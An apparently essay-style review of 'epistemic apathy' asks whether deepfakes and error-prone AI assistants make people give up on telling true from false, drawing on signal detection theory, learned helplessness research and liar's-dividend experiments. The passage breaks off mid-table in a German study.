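# Epistemic apathy: do synthetic media and unreliable AI make people give up on the truth?

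## What it means to give up on telling true from false

Epistemic apathy means no longer trying to find out what is true, because doing so seems futile or not worth the effort. Journalists and researchers began to worry about it, under other names, around 2018, when hobbyists became able to use software for making synthetic media (images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered). The worry now extends to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which people ask for information or judgement and which sometimes get things wrong. Most public discussion of both technologies concerns people who believe too much. Apathy is the opposite problem, and it is harder to observe because people who have stopped looking for the truth leave little evidence that they have stopped.

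Suppose that two weeks before an election, a woman sees a video of her town's mayor taking an envelope of cash from a builder. The mayor says it is a deepfake, a realistic piece of synthetic media showing something that never happened. She might believe the video. She might give it to an AI assistant, read that it is probably AI-generated, and check no further. She might decide that nobody can trust any video these days. Or she might think there is no way of knowing and stop caring.

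Believing the video or the assistant becomes overtrust only when she relies on it more than its accuracy warrants. If the assistant judges seven in ten such videos correctly and she treats its verdict as near certain, she overtrusts it, even when the verdict is right.

If she dismisses all video, she has generalized doubt, meaning that she believes both genuine and fake footage less than before but is no better at telling them apart. She still has an opinion about the mayor's video, perhaps a firm one, and she may be looking hard for the truth elsewhere, such as in the town's accounts.

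Epistemic apathy means shrugging off the question of whether something is true, but not everyone who shrugs has given up on the truth. Someone who never cared about town politics has not given anything up. Someone who looked for a video's original footage, found nothing decisive and suspended judgement has done what a careful person should do, although she and an apathetic voter would both tell a pollster "don't know".

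The definition also doesn't settle whether giving up is foolish, because the time it takes to find out the truth varies enormously. WITNESS's *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), which summarises a meeting the human rights video organisation held with technologists, researchers and journalists, lists a reverse image search as the quickest check, at about thirty seconds. It also gives an example of a check that takes three days, verifying a single image from Ghouta, in Syria, and few voters could spend that long checking a claim about the mayor.

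### Where the terms came from

The term's closest predecessor is "reality apathy", which writers usually credit to Aviv Ovadya, an engineer who had warned technology companies about misinformation shortly before the 2016 US election. Charlie Warzel's *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* (2018), a BuzzFeed News profile of Ovadya published that February, lists it among three terms "already coined" for what was coming. Only "reality apathy" describes an effect on the audience, since the other two, "automated laser phishing" and "human puppets", name ways of deceiving people.

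In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, an essay from that spring that does not use the phrase, Ovadya (2018) asked which would hurt civilization more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". The first is generalized doubt on the largest possible scale, but it is not yet apathy, because people who believed nothing could still be searching for the truth. The fear that such doubt leads to apathy is older than AI. The WITNESS summary quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who said that a people who can no longer believe anything lose their capacity to act, think and judge.

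The meaning of "reality apathy" then broadened. Wehsener (2020), in *Digital Threats to Democracy*, defined it as the perception that making a positive impact on the world is "simply too hard". Her account combines false information with compassion fatigue (numbness from watching one disaster after another) and learned helplessness (passivity after repeated experience of outcomes one cannot control). Some of the experts she interviewed expected people to give up sorting true content from false, conclude that activism achieves nothing, and vote less. But feeling powerless is different from giving up on telling true from false, since someone can know exactly what is happening in a famine and still feel unable to help.

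More recent writing comes closer to separating the outcomes. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two ways a society flooded with synthetic content can fail: people may believe convincing fabrications (credulity) or believe nothing, including true evidence (cynicism). It separately mentions a "reality fatigue" in which individuals withdraw from civic and informational life. The paper is a conceptual argument with a set of cases, mostly of fraud and manipulation, and it does not measure the fatigue. In January 2026, NBC News's *AI Is Intensifying a 'Collapse' of Trust Online, Experts Say* quoted Renee Hobbs, a professor of communication studies at the University of Rhode Island, who called disengagement "a logical response" to constant doubt. Her greater fear was that people would lose the motivation to seek the truth. This is probably the plainest recent statement of the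 worry, but it is one expert's prediction.

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) named it in *Deep Fakes*, a draft dated 14 July 2018 that the *California Law Review* published in final form in 2019. The idea had already come up at the WITNESS meeting on 11 June 2018, where participants considered perpetrators who would reflexively claim "That's a deepfake" when faced with incriminating footage. The meeting's summary describes the inability to show that anything is real as a greater worry than forgery.

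The tactic needs no deepfake, only a genuine recording, an accused person willing to lie about it, and an audience that has learned how convincing fakes can be. In the published text of *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron contrast this bare denial with a riskier move, in which the accused forges a recording that seems to contradict the charge and hopes that nobody with the technical skill will expose it. They argue that the benefit of denial grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, so a campaign to protect voters from forged videos may help a guilty mayor dismiss a real one.

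The mayor survives if enough voters become unsure, whether or not any of them stop trying to find out the truth, and his denial may make some look harder. Experiments on whether such denials work are therefore primarily evidence about belief, and are evidence about apathy only if they also record what people do next.

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that easy forgery will not destroy confidence in recordings, because viewers have always depended on other people to keep recordings trustworthy. He rejects the claim that video used to work like eyesight, letting viewers learn from it without trusting whoever made it, and that deepfakes have ended this. Photographs have long been easy to fake, but newspaper photographs stayed trustworthy because the trade regards manipulation as unprofessional and punishes it. On this view, deceptive deepfakes do some damage,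 as any breach of the norms would, but they do not create a wholly new situation. The main question is whether the people who make and circulate recordings still enforce those norms.

A related objection is that warnings about deepfakes could themselves bring about the loss of trust they predict. The guest in Marketplace's interview *Should we worry about deepfakes and an epistemic apocalypse* (2023) argued that seeing one deepfake does not make a person sceptical about every video, whereas reading a persuasive book about the coming apocalypse might. Chesney and Citron would probably agree that warnings can have this effect, since their liar's dividend depends on it. It is an empirical question whether warnings make people better at spotting fakes or just make them say "fake" more often.

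### Measuring doubt separately from ability

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, offers a way to define what it means to give up on telling true from false. When a researcher shows people a mix of true and false news items and asks them to call each one true or false, there are four possible results, as *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* sets out. Calling a true item true is a hit, and calling it false is a miss. Calling a false item true is a false alarm, and calling it false is a correct rejection. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are enough to describe all four, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

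The theory assumes that every item gives a person some impression of truth, stronger or weaker. True items give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, and in the standard version each forms a bell curve of the same width. The person has a cut-off and says "true" to anything above it. Discernment, the ability to tell true from false, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime"). Response bias is a general leaning towards one answer whatever the item, and c measures it as the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Writing z(p) for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations (a half becomes 0, and 80% becomes about 0.842), the formulas are:

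d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose that before a warning about deepfakes, people judge 80% of true items and 40% of false items to be true. After the warning, they judge 60% of true items and 20% of false items to be true.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True items called true (H) | 80% | 60% |
| False items called true (F) | 40% | 20% |
| Discernment, d′ | about 1.10 | about 1.10 |
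| Response bias, c | about −0.29 | about +0.29 |
| Accuracy if half the items are true | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 90% of the items are true | 78% | 62% |

Before the warning, d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or 1.095. Afterwards the two numbers swap places, so the sum is the same. The warning moved only the cut-off. People who leaned towards "true" now lean equally far towards "false", and they are no better at telling the difference, so the warning has produced only generalized doubt. A researcher who tested only false items would report that the warning halved belief in fakes, which would be correct but quite misleading.

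The last two rows of the table show why the mix of items matters. With equal numbers of true and false items, the gain from rejecting more fakes cancels the loss from rejecting more true items. Outside the laboratory, a person may meet far more true items than false. If 90 out of 100 items are true, the warned reader rejects eight of the ten fakes instead of six, but also wrongly rejects eighteen more true items. If 90 are false instead, the same shift raises accuracy from 62% to 78%, so heavy suspicion is sensible where nearly everything is fake. Ferrara's claim that societies may "rationally discount" digital evidence therefore depends on how much of that evidence is false, and on whether people have an easier way of sorting it.

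Studies can report the same response bias with opposite signs, so anyone comparing them has to check what a positive value means in each. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, as in the formula above, a negative c means a leaning towards "true". In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people, a positive value means a leaning towards "true". *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* uses a different statistic, the natural logarithm of a quantity called beta, whose positive values mean a leaning towards "false".

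Conversely, people's ability to tell true from false can change while their bias does not. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants who were hurried as they judged headlines were 69.6% accurate, against 72.7% for those who were not. Their estimated discernment was also lower, at 1.17 against 1.44, but their leaning towards either answer stayed the same.

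That result is a reason to be cautious about inferring apathy from a drop in d′. People who no longer care and click at random will have a d′ near zero, but d′ also falls when people care but lack the time, or when the fakes improve. Both measures also require an answer, so neither can be applied to the woman who scrolled past the mayor's video without giving one.

### What would count as evidence of apathy

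Evidence of apathy has to concern effort. The most direct evidence is that people search less often for original footage or consult a second source less often, even when they have the means to check and some stake in the answer. Less checking points to apathy when nothing has taken its place and people are no surer of the answer than before. People may also check less because they have found a reliable local newspaper, or because they ask an AI assistant instead of searching, in which case their problem, if they have one, may be overtrust.

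Lower news use is a second, weaker sign, because people also stop following the news when they are busy or when it makes them miserable, which is closer to Wehsener's compassion fatigue. A researcher would need to show that fakes or faulty AI answers caused the drop, ideally by exposing some people to them and not others.

A rise in "don't know" answers would also be consistent with apathy, but people who are searching carefully give that answer as readily as people who have given up. The two groups differ in what they do when somebody offers them a way to find out, so a study could better distinguish them by following each "don't know" with a link to the evidence and recording who opens it.

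The fourth sign is less willingness to spend money or time on accuracy. Participants could give up part of their fee to learn which of the videos they had watched were real. In principle, this measure can separate the two reasons in the definition of apathy. A person who refuses to pay for a fact-check but would pay for a guaranteed correct answer still values the truth but thinks the ordinary effort is futile, perhaps because she has low self-efficacy (little belief that she can do the task herself). A person who refuses to pay for either has decided that the truth is not worth the money.

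The figure researchers most often have is a fall in reported trust, which is not on this list. Trust is an attitude towards a source. If the woman with the phone tells a survey that she trusts online news less than last year, she may be the voter who now reads the town's accounts, the one who rejects every video, or the one who scrolls on. She may also be right to trust it less, if what she sees online has become less reliable, and her lower trust would then correct earlier overtrust.

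In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, the political communication scholars Vaccari and Chadwick describe a feared spiral in which uncertainty breeds distrust, distrust breeds cynicism, and cynicism makes people careless about the quality of what they share. Each step is a separate claim that could be false. Distrust may make one person cynical and lead another to look for a second source, and a survey that measures only distrust will not distinguish between them.

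## Why people might stop trying: the theories

Some psychologists think people give up when their efforts keep failing, and that could include efforts to find out what is true. A simpler possibility is that checking takes more effort than the answer is worth. Several philosophers argue that fakes make the evidence itself less reliable, so looking harder achieves less than it used to. Each of these theories could be true of different people, but they call for different remedies.

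### Learned helplessness

The idea of learned helplessness comes from experiments on dogs. Seligman and Maier (1967, *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*) strapped dogs into a harness and gave them 64 electric shocks each. Eight dogs could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Another eight received shocks of the same average length, but pressing the panel did nothing, and they typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. A day later the experimenters put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping a shoulder-high barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to end the shocks in the harness failed to escape in at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs that had been able to end them failed that often, and only one of eight dogs that had never been in the harness did.

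The two harness groups had received equivalent shocks, so Seligman and Maier concluded that the difference lay in what the dogs had learned about control. In their sense, a dog has no control when the chance of the shock ending is the same whatever it does:

P(shock ends | press) = P(shock ends | no press)

A dog that expects its actions to make no difference has no reason to try, and it may carry that expectation to a new place where trying would work. The expectation is hard to change. Some helpless dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but went back to enduring it on later trials. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, relieved the passivity only by repeatedly forcing dogs to make the movement that ended the shock. However, dogs that had learned to jump the barrier before receiving uncontrollable shocks still escaped normally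 afterwards.

The human experiment closest to spotting fakes is in Hiroto and Seligman (1975), *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*. Students saw cards with two patterns on each and tried to work out which feature, such as a square border, the experimenter had chosen as correct. For some students there was no right answer. The experimenter said "correct" half the time and "incorrect" half the time, on a fixed schedule, and rejected whatever solution they finally offered. After three such puzzles, these students were worse than others at finding out how to turn off a loud noise. They were not significantly worse at solving anagrams, but when the experimenters repeated the procedure with new groups of eight, four puzzles did impair anagram solving.

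If the same thing happens with videos, a person who keeps learning that her guesses were wrong, however hard she looked, will put less effort into judging the next video, even if she could have judged it correctly. That drop in effort would be apathy. But Hiroto and Seligman measured performance. When they asked the students how hard they had tried, those given insoluble puzzles said they had tried as hard as everyone else. Either the students misjudged their own effort or they did worse for some reason other than giving up.

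### Why people think they failed

Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) argued in *Learned Helplessness in Humans* that when people fail, they ask why, and the explanation they settle on determines how long their helplessness lasts and how far it spreads. In their account, it lasts longer if people expect the cause to persist, and spreads further if they think the cause affects many tasks rather than one. They also distinguished personal from universal helplessness. A student who works hard, fails and decides he is stupid has personal helplessness, because he thinks his classmates could have passed. A father who cannot save his child from incurable leukaemia has universal helplessness, because he thinks nobody could.

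For a viewer who has just found out that a fake deceived her, the theory makes predictions like these:

| Her explanation | Kind of helplessness | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell what's real online" | Personal, lasting, general | She stops checking most things and thinks less of herself |
| "Nobody can tell what's real any more" | Universal, lasting, general | She stops checking most things, but her self-esteem survives |
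| "Nobody can spot a cloned voice" | Universal, lasting, specific | She gives up on voice recordings but still checks videos |
| "I was in a hurry that time" | Personal, passing, specific | She checks the next video as usual |

Headlines about fakes that now fool even experts encourage the explanation in the second row. According to Abramson and colleagues, that explanation should protect readers' self-esteem but not restore their effort, because expecting to fail is enough to stop someone trying, even if everyone else would fail too. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) reports an earlier experiment that suggests otherwise. Depressed participants did much better on later anagrams when they blamed their earlier failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than on their own incompetence. The paper concludes that failure alone is apparently not enough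 to make people helpless, and that it does so when it lowers their belief in their own competence. If that is right, hearing that everyone struggles with deepfakes might help people keep trying.

Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the theory of self-efficacy, made a related distinction in 1977, which Abramson and colleagues quote. People may give up because they doubt they can do what the task requires, or because they trust their skill but expect it to make no difference. Practice would help a viewer of the mayor's video who doesn't know how to run a reverse image search, but it would do little for one who runs such searches easily and expects them to find nothing. That viewer needs better evidence to be available, such as provenance data attached to the recording during filming.

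Self-efficacy theory predicts that people who repeatedly fail to spot fakes will lose confidence in their ability, and so avoid the task and put their effort elsewhere. But high confidence combined with heavy social media use went with less political knowledge in three studies by Hopp and Kazmi (2023), reported in *Assessing the potential conditioning effects of mis and disinformation self-efficacy*. They had predicted that people who felt able to recognise misinformation would learn more about politics from social media. The finding is a correlation, and political knowledge is not a measure of how often people check claims. Still, people who overrate their ability may see no need to check, and raising their confidence further would make that worse.

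### The theory reversed

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed the central claim of their theory. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged harm, and that animals learn control instead. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes what changed their minds. One reason was that the passivity usually wore off within two or three days, which is odd if the animal has learned a lasting fact about the world. Experiments on rats then pointed to a different mechanism. Prolonged shock strongly activates a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes the rat passive. When a rat discovers that turning a wheel ends the shock, a region of its prefrontal cortex detects the connection and quietens those cells.

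The best evidence comes from experiments that separated having control from detecting it. When researchers silenced the prefrontal region in rats that could end the shocks, the rats turned the wheel as well as ever but later behaved as if they had had no control. When researchers activated the region in rats that could not end the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. Rats that had controlled shocks in adolescence were still protected 56 days later, as adults. Most of this work used male rats. Control did not protect females, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit, which uses a different circuit.

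In the original version of the theory, each fake that deceives a viewer can teach her that effort is futile. In the revised version, she is passive because nothing has taught her that checking works, so her past successes matter more than the number of her failures. If the revised version is right, practice with checks that succeed might protect her better than a modest fall in the number of fakes. However, Baratta and colleagues note that activating the prefrontal region protected rats only if it happened during a shock. A pleasant online quiz about deepfakes might therefore teach the skill without building lasting resilience, but this extrapolates a long way from rats, and Baratta and colleagues themselves call their application to humans speculative.

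The field has not settled on the new version either. A 2021 commentary, *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, argues that there is still too little evidence to deny that animals learn helplessness. A 2025 review by Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, says that repeatedly perceiving a lack of control may lead to helplessness, which is close to the original idea.

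### How well the comparison with fakes holds up

The dogs were in pain and could not leave, whereas someone with a mistaken belief about a video often suffers no harm and can scroll on. If passivity is a reaction to prolonged harm, as Maier and Seligman now think, the theory may not explain much about people looking at their phones. The experiments with insoluble puzzles partly address this objection, because they involved no shock or noise. But the puzzles were still unpleasant, and students who had worked on them reported more frustration, on average, than students who had sat through noise they could not stop (5.3 against 3.6).

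Those students also heard about every mistake. A viewer may never learn that a video deceived her, and then she has no experience of failure to learn helplessness from. But she does hear the general warning that nobody can tell real from fake any more. In an experiment with loud noise, Hiroto (1974) found that people told the task was a matter of chance became more helpless than people told it was a matter of skill. A warning that spotting fakes is now guesswork resembles the instruction about chance, and it could discourage someone who has never knowingly failed. This is only suggestive, since Hiroto's participants also had to cope with unpleasant noise.

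It is also unclear how widely the effect spreads. Hiroto and Seligman noted that their students saw the two tasks as parts of one experiment, and the researchers did not know whether any helplessness continued outside the laboratory. Apathy about the news would have to spread much further, from one video to a whole category of evidence, and last for months.

The comparison with the dogs fits better when mistakes hurt. Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, recounts how fraudsters in 2019 imitated the voice of an energy company's chief executive and persuaded an employee to transfer $243,000. An employee who has to answer such calls and keeps misjudging them is more like the dogs than most voters are. A dog that stops trying still gets shocked, whereas a voter who stops checking videos saves herself work, so her passivity may be a choice.

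### When checking is not worth the cost

Suppose 30% of the political videos the woman sees are fake. She wants to label each one correctly, and she considers calling a real video fake as bad as calling a fake one real. If she calls every video real, she is right 70% of the time without any effort. A check that is right for 90% of real videos and 90% of fake ones raises her accuracy to 90%, a gain of 20 percentage points.

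Now suppose she believes the check is only 60% accurate. Out of 100 videos, it will flag 18 of the 30 fakes, but it will also wrongly flag 28 of the 70 real ones. Even a flagged video is more likely to be real than fake, so she should go on calling it real whatever the check shows, and running the check isn't worth any effort.

If half the videos are fake, guessing gets her only 50%, and the same weak check adds 10 points. Writing a for the accuracy of the check and p for the share of videos that are fake, the gain is

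gain = a − max(p, 1 − p), or zero if that is negative.

| Share of videos that are fake | Accuracy without checking | Gain from a 90% check | Gain from a 60% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 30% | 70% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 50% | 40 points | 10 points |
| 70% | 70% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 points |

More fakes therefore make her more likely to check until they make up half of what she sees. Beyond that, they make her less likely to check, because she can call everything fake and usually be right. Losing confidence in the check can make her less likely to use it, but never more likely. Her choice depends on what she believes about the check and the videos, since she makes it before she knows how either will turn out.

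A warning about deepfakes can change both how common a person thinks fakes are and how accurate she thinks her checks are. For example, she might at first think that 30% of videos are fake and her checks are 90% accurate, then conclude from the warning that half are fake and her checks are 60% accurate. The accuracy she expects to gain by checking would fall from 20 percentage points to 10. If she had at first thought her checks were only 75% accurate, her expected gain would instead rise from 5 points to 10. Whether a warning makes people check more or less could therefore depend on what they believed before it.

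Whether a check is worth doing depends on how long it takes. Suppose she would spend ten minutes to turn a wrong answer into a right one. A gain of 20 percentage points is then worth two minutes, which is more than enough for a thirty-second reverse image search but not for the three days it took to verify one image from Ghouta. The value of a check also depends on whether one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose dismissing a real video does 1 unit of harm and believing a fake does 3. If 30% of videos are fake, her best policy without checking is to call them all fake, for an average harm of 0.70 per video. Following the check that is right 60% of the time lowers this to 0.64, so even that weak check is worth a little time.

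Most voters have little at stake. Cavedon-Taylor cites an old argument from the economist Anthony Downs that staying ignorant can be rational because becoming politically informed is a burden. People can also pay someone else to do the checking, and in one economic model, fakes raise demand for trustworthy news for this reason. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, points out that even a person who is confident she can tell real science from fake may think it takes too much effort. Such a person doesn't check, despite having high self-efficacy and no learned helplessness.

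This suggests another way to tell the two kinds of apathy apart, besides seeing what people will pay for. A person who stopped checking because it takes too much effort should start again when offered a quick and accurate check. A helpless person may ignore the offer, or use it once and then give up again, as the dogs did after an occasional successful jump.

### What fakes do to evidence

The philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the information a video carries. Harris explains the argument with Fallis's example of snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring. The colouring is a reliable sign of venom where only coral snakes live, but a weaker one where both live. In the same way, a video of an event is weaker evidence once people can easily fake such videos.

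Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the mayor takes bribes. If a video like the one she saw is 90 times as likely to appear when a mayor is guilty as when he is innocent, it should raise her estimate to about 91%. If convincing fakes reduce that ratio to nine, the same video should still raise her estimate, but only to 50%.

Regina Rini, another philosopher, calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, which is what people learn from being told. A recording can correct a false account, and the possibility that one exists gives people a reason not to lie. Rini thinks recordings can play this role only if viewers don't have to trust whoever made them. Otherwise, a video is just more testimony. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, considers this a more substantial argument than Fallis's. If Rini is right, the video is less able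 to settle for the woman what the mayor did, and the mayor is less afraid to lie about it.

Both arguments give a reason why checking might be less accurate, and by the calculation above a less accurate check may not be worth making, though neither argument is about motivation. Harris argues that people who know how many fakes there are online may become reluctant to form beliefs from anything they see there. That would protect them from some falsehoods but also deprive them of knowledge, since knowing something requires believing it. He also argues that fakes can threaten knowledge even in a place that has none, as long as it is likely to have some.

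Rippon (2024), in *Evidential Incognizance*, uses the term for a general failure to recognise evidence, or its full force, in some area of knowledge. He distinguishes this vice from a lack of curiosity. Someone with it may want to know whether the mayor is corrupt, read the town's accounts, and regard them as just another thing somebody has put out. Rippon thinks populist politicians deliberately encourage the vice by attacking all their critics at once. His examples include the Hungarian government under Viktor Orbán, which dismissed independent organisations and media as products of a "Soros empire". He expects the condition to weaken people's motivation over time, so it could lead to apathy. An easy, accurate check would do little for someone in this state, because she would not accept its result.

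Ignoring evidence can also be sensible. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that if bad arguments in a field persuade him as easily as good ones, he should ignore how persuasive they are and accept what most specialists think. In terms of the earlier example, his own assessment of the arguments was a check no better than chance, so it wasn't worth making however little effort it took.

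Alexander still wants the right answer and delegates the work of finding it to specialists, so his position is not epistemic apathy, despite the essay's title. But he has to be able to identify the specialists, which is harder when the fakes include fraudulent science and invented people, both of which Harris discusses. A person who ignores arguments she cannot assess and also doubts every expert has no method left for finding the right answer.

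Habgood-Coote replies to the pessimists that delegation is normal and that recordings have always depended on it. He draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's work on instruments. A person who reads a thermometer doesn't know who designed or tested it, but relies on a practice of making and maintaining thermometers properly. People rely on news reporting in a similar way when they reason that if something were true, they would have heard about it by now. The woman might think that if the mayor's video were genuine, the local paper would have reported it, which doesn't require her to spot a fake by eye. Habgood-Coote also doubts Rini's view that recordings have to serve as an independent foundation for testimony, since people may be able to check several imperfect sources against one another.

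I think this is a good answer to the claim that deepfakes must destroy knowledge, but a weaker answer to the worry about apathy.

It works only where the practices still function and people believe they do. If the town's newspaper has closed, the woman can't infer anything from silence about the video. She may also give up unnecessarily if the town has a good newspaper but she wrongly distrusts it.

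Cavedon-Taylor criticises Rini's pessimism on different grounds. In April 2025 he argued that deepfakes had clearly harmed many individuals, especially women whose faces appear in fake pornography, but that there was no evidence that they had disrupted an election. He cites an analysis of attempts to influence voters with deepfakes in ten countries during 2023, which concluded that they had little effect on the results. He argues that this is because politics in many democracies already contains so much spin and lying that deepfakes can hardly make it worse. Election results are a poor measure of apathy, because people can stop looking for the truth and still vote as they always have. But if he is right about the state of politics, some voters may have given up on the truth before they saw any deepfakes.

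## Experiments on calling a real recording fake

A politician who calls a genuine video a deepfake benefits only if voters end up thinking better of him than if he had responded another way. Researchers have tested this by showing people real scandals, varying the politician's response, and asking what they think of him. The comparison matters because falsely claiming a deepfake may help him more than staying silent but no more than apologizing.

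### Five experiments in the United States

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first such experiments, five surveys of 15,287 American adults in total, between February 2021 and November 2022. They preregistered all five, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In Study 1 and its exact repeat, Study 4, about half the participants watched a roughly ten-second video and the rest read a transcript. In the other three studies, everyone read text.

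In four of the studies, the politician then either said nothing or denied the story in one of two ways. *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a plain-language brief from the research network EGAP, quotes both denials. One stressed general uncertainty ("you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there"). The other blamed the politician's enemies ("my opponents would say anything to hurt me") and appealed to loyal supporters. If the participant had watched a video, the politician also called it a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues expected the uncertainty denial to work best on independents, by leaving them unsure what had happened, and the blaming denial on the politician's own party.

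Participants rated how much they agreed that they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each denial raised the combined score compared with silence. By convention in political psychology, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| | Stressing uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Study 1 (February 2021) | 0.19 | 0.15 |
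| Text, Study 4 (November 2022) | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, all four studies combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, Study 1 | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Video, Study 4 | no significant effect | 0.14 |

In Study 1, 44% of people who read the text and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. In Study 4, the share fell from 58% to about 49%.

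The denials worked on more people than the researchers had expected. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party. Pleading uncertainty raised support no more among independents than in his own party. Members of the opposing party typically moved only from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" when asked whether they would support him, which would not win him many votes.

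The denials did much less against video, where only blaming opponents in Study 4 had a significant effect. Few people say they would donate to a disgraced politician, whatever he says, so Schiff and colleagues also recalculated the Study 4 results without the donation question. In their *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*, the two denials then raise support by an average of 0.11 after a video and 0.23 after text. At least in that study, calling a video fake raised support about half as much as calling a written report fake.

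It is unclear why blaming opponents worked against video in 2022 but not in 2021. By Study 4 only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in Study 1, which may have made the claim more plausible. But Study 4 also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. It also used a different survey platform, whose participants paid far more attention (96% passed both attention checks, against 44% in Study 1). Part of the gap between video and text may come from the wording. Participants who read a transcript saw the politician say only that the story was false, while those who watched a video saw him claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more specific accusation and perhaps a less likely one.

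### Compared with an apology or a plain denial

In Study 3, which used only text, the politician responded to the story by pleading uncertainty, apologising, or flatly denying it without mentioning misinformation. Pleading uncertainty produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising. The flat denial produced 0.05 more than apologising, but that difference could be chance, as could the difference between pleading uncertainty and the flat denial.

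That last result complicates Chesney and Citron's argument that liars benefit more once the public knows about fakes. If "I never said it" works about as well as "you can't know what's true these days", the politicians in these experiments may have gained a benefit that liars have always been able to get. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They add that flat denials may also work better than they used to, because people have heard so much about misinformation, but they have no older data to compare with.

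Trust in the media changed little, and neither denial lowered it significantly in the four studies that compared denials with silence. Only 23% to 33% of the participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. In Study 3, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the uncertainty denial than after the apology. But the apology may have raised trust, rather than the denial lowering it, because a politician who apologises confirms that the journalists got the story right.

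In Study 2, Schiff and colleagues also tested whether a fact-check could undo the effect of a denial. Some participants read the uncertainty denial and then a statement, supposedly from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, confirming that the politician had made the remarks. Support was 0.08 standard deviations higher after the denial alone than after silence, but 0.01 lower than after silence when the fact-check was added. This result is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one. The denial raised support less in Study 2 than in any of the other studies, so the fact-check had little gain to remove. Participants also saw no reply to the fact-check, whereas a real politician would respond.

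Fact-checks seem to do less for politicians who are victims of fakes. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which fact-checks did not fully undo the harm that deepfakes had done to politicians' reputations. The two findings are compatible if a damaging story tends to keep affecting how people see a politician. Confirming a scandal then only requires reminding people of it, whereas exposing a fake requires getting them to stop holding it against the politician.

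### What participants believed afterwards

A denial could win support without changing anyone's mind about the facts, for instance by making the politician look like a fighter. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, Schiff and colleagues found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. But they had asked whether participants believed "the story about the politician", which might have been read as either the original report or the politician's version. In Study 5, they instead quoted the remark and asked whether the politician "really said" it.

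| Did the politician really say it? | No response | Stressing uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 44% | 36% | 35% |
| Chose the midpoint | 31% | 36% | 38% |
| Disagreed | 25% | 29% | 28% |

Both denials lowered belief, mostly by increasing the share of people at the midpoint of the scale. Compared with silence, blaming opponents reduced the share of believers by about nine percentage points. It increased the share at the midpoint by nearly seven points and the share who thought the politician had not said it by only about two. The uncertainty denial increased these two shares by closer to five and three points.

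So the mayor's lie might leave more voters unsure than convinced. But people who give a midpoint answer, like those who say "don't know" in a poll, could just as easily be waiting for better evidence as have given up on the truth.

### A German experiment with video

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) thought it was too early to conclude that video protects the public against false claims that a real recording is fake. In early 2024, they showed German-speaking participants genuine footage of one of two US politicians, a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut, slurring and pausing. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read one of two responses written by the researchers, either an apology or a statement that called the video a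 deepfake and stressed general uncertainty. After the researchers excluded careless responses, 182 participants remained, mostly students, with an average age of 30.

| Average rating | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, Texas politician (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, Connecticut politician (1–7) | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video was manipulated, Texas politician (1–7) | 5.21 | 4.09 |
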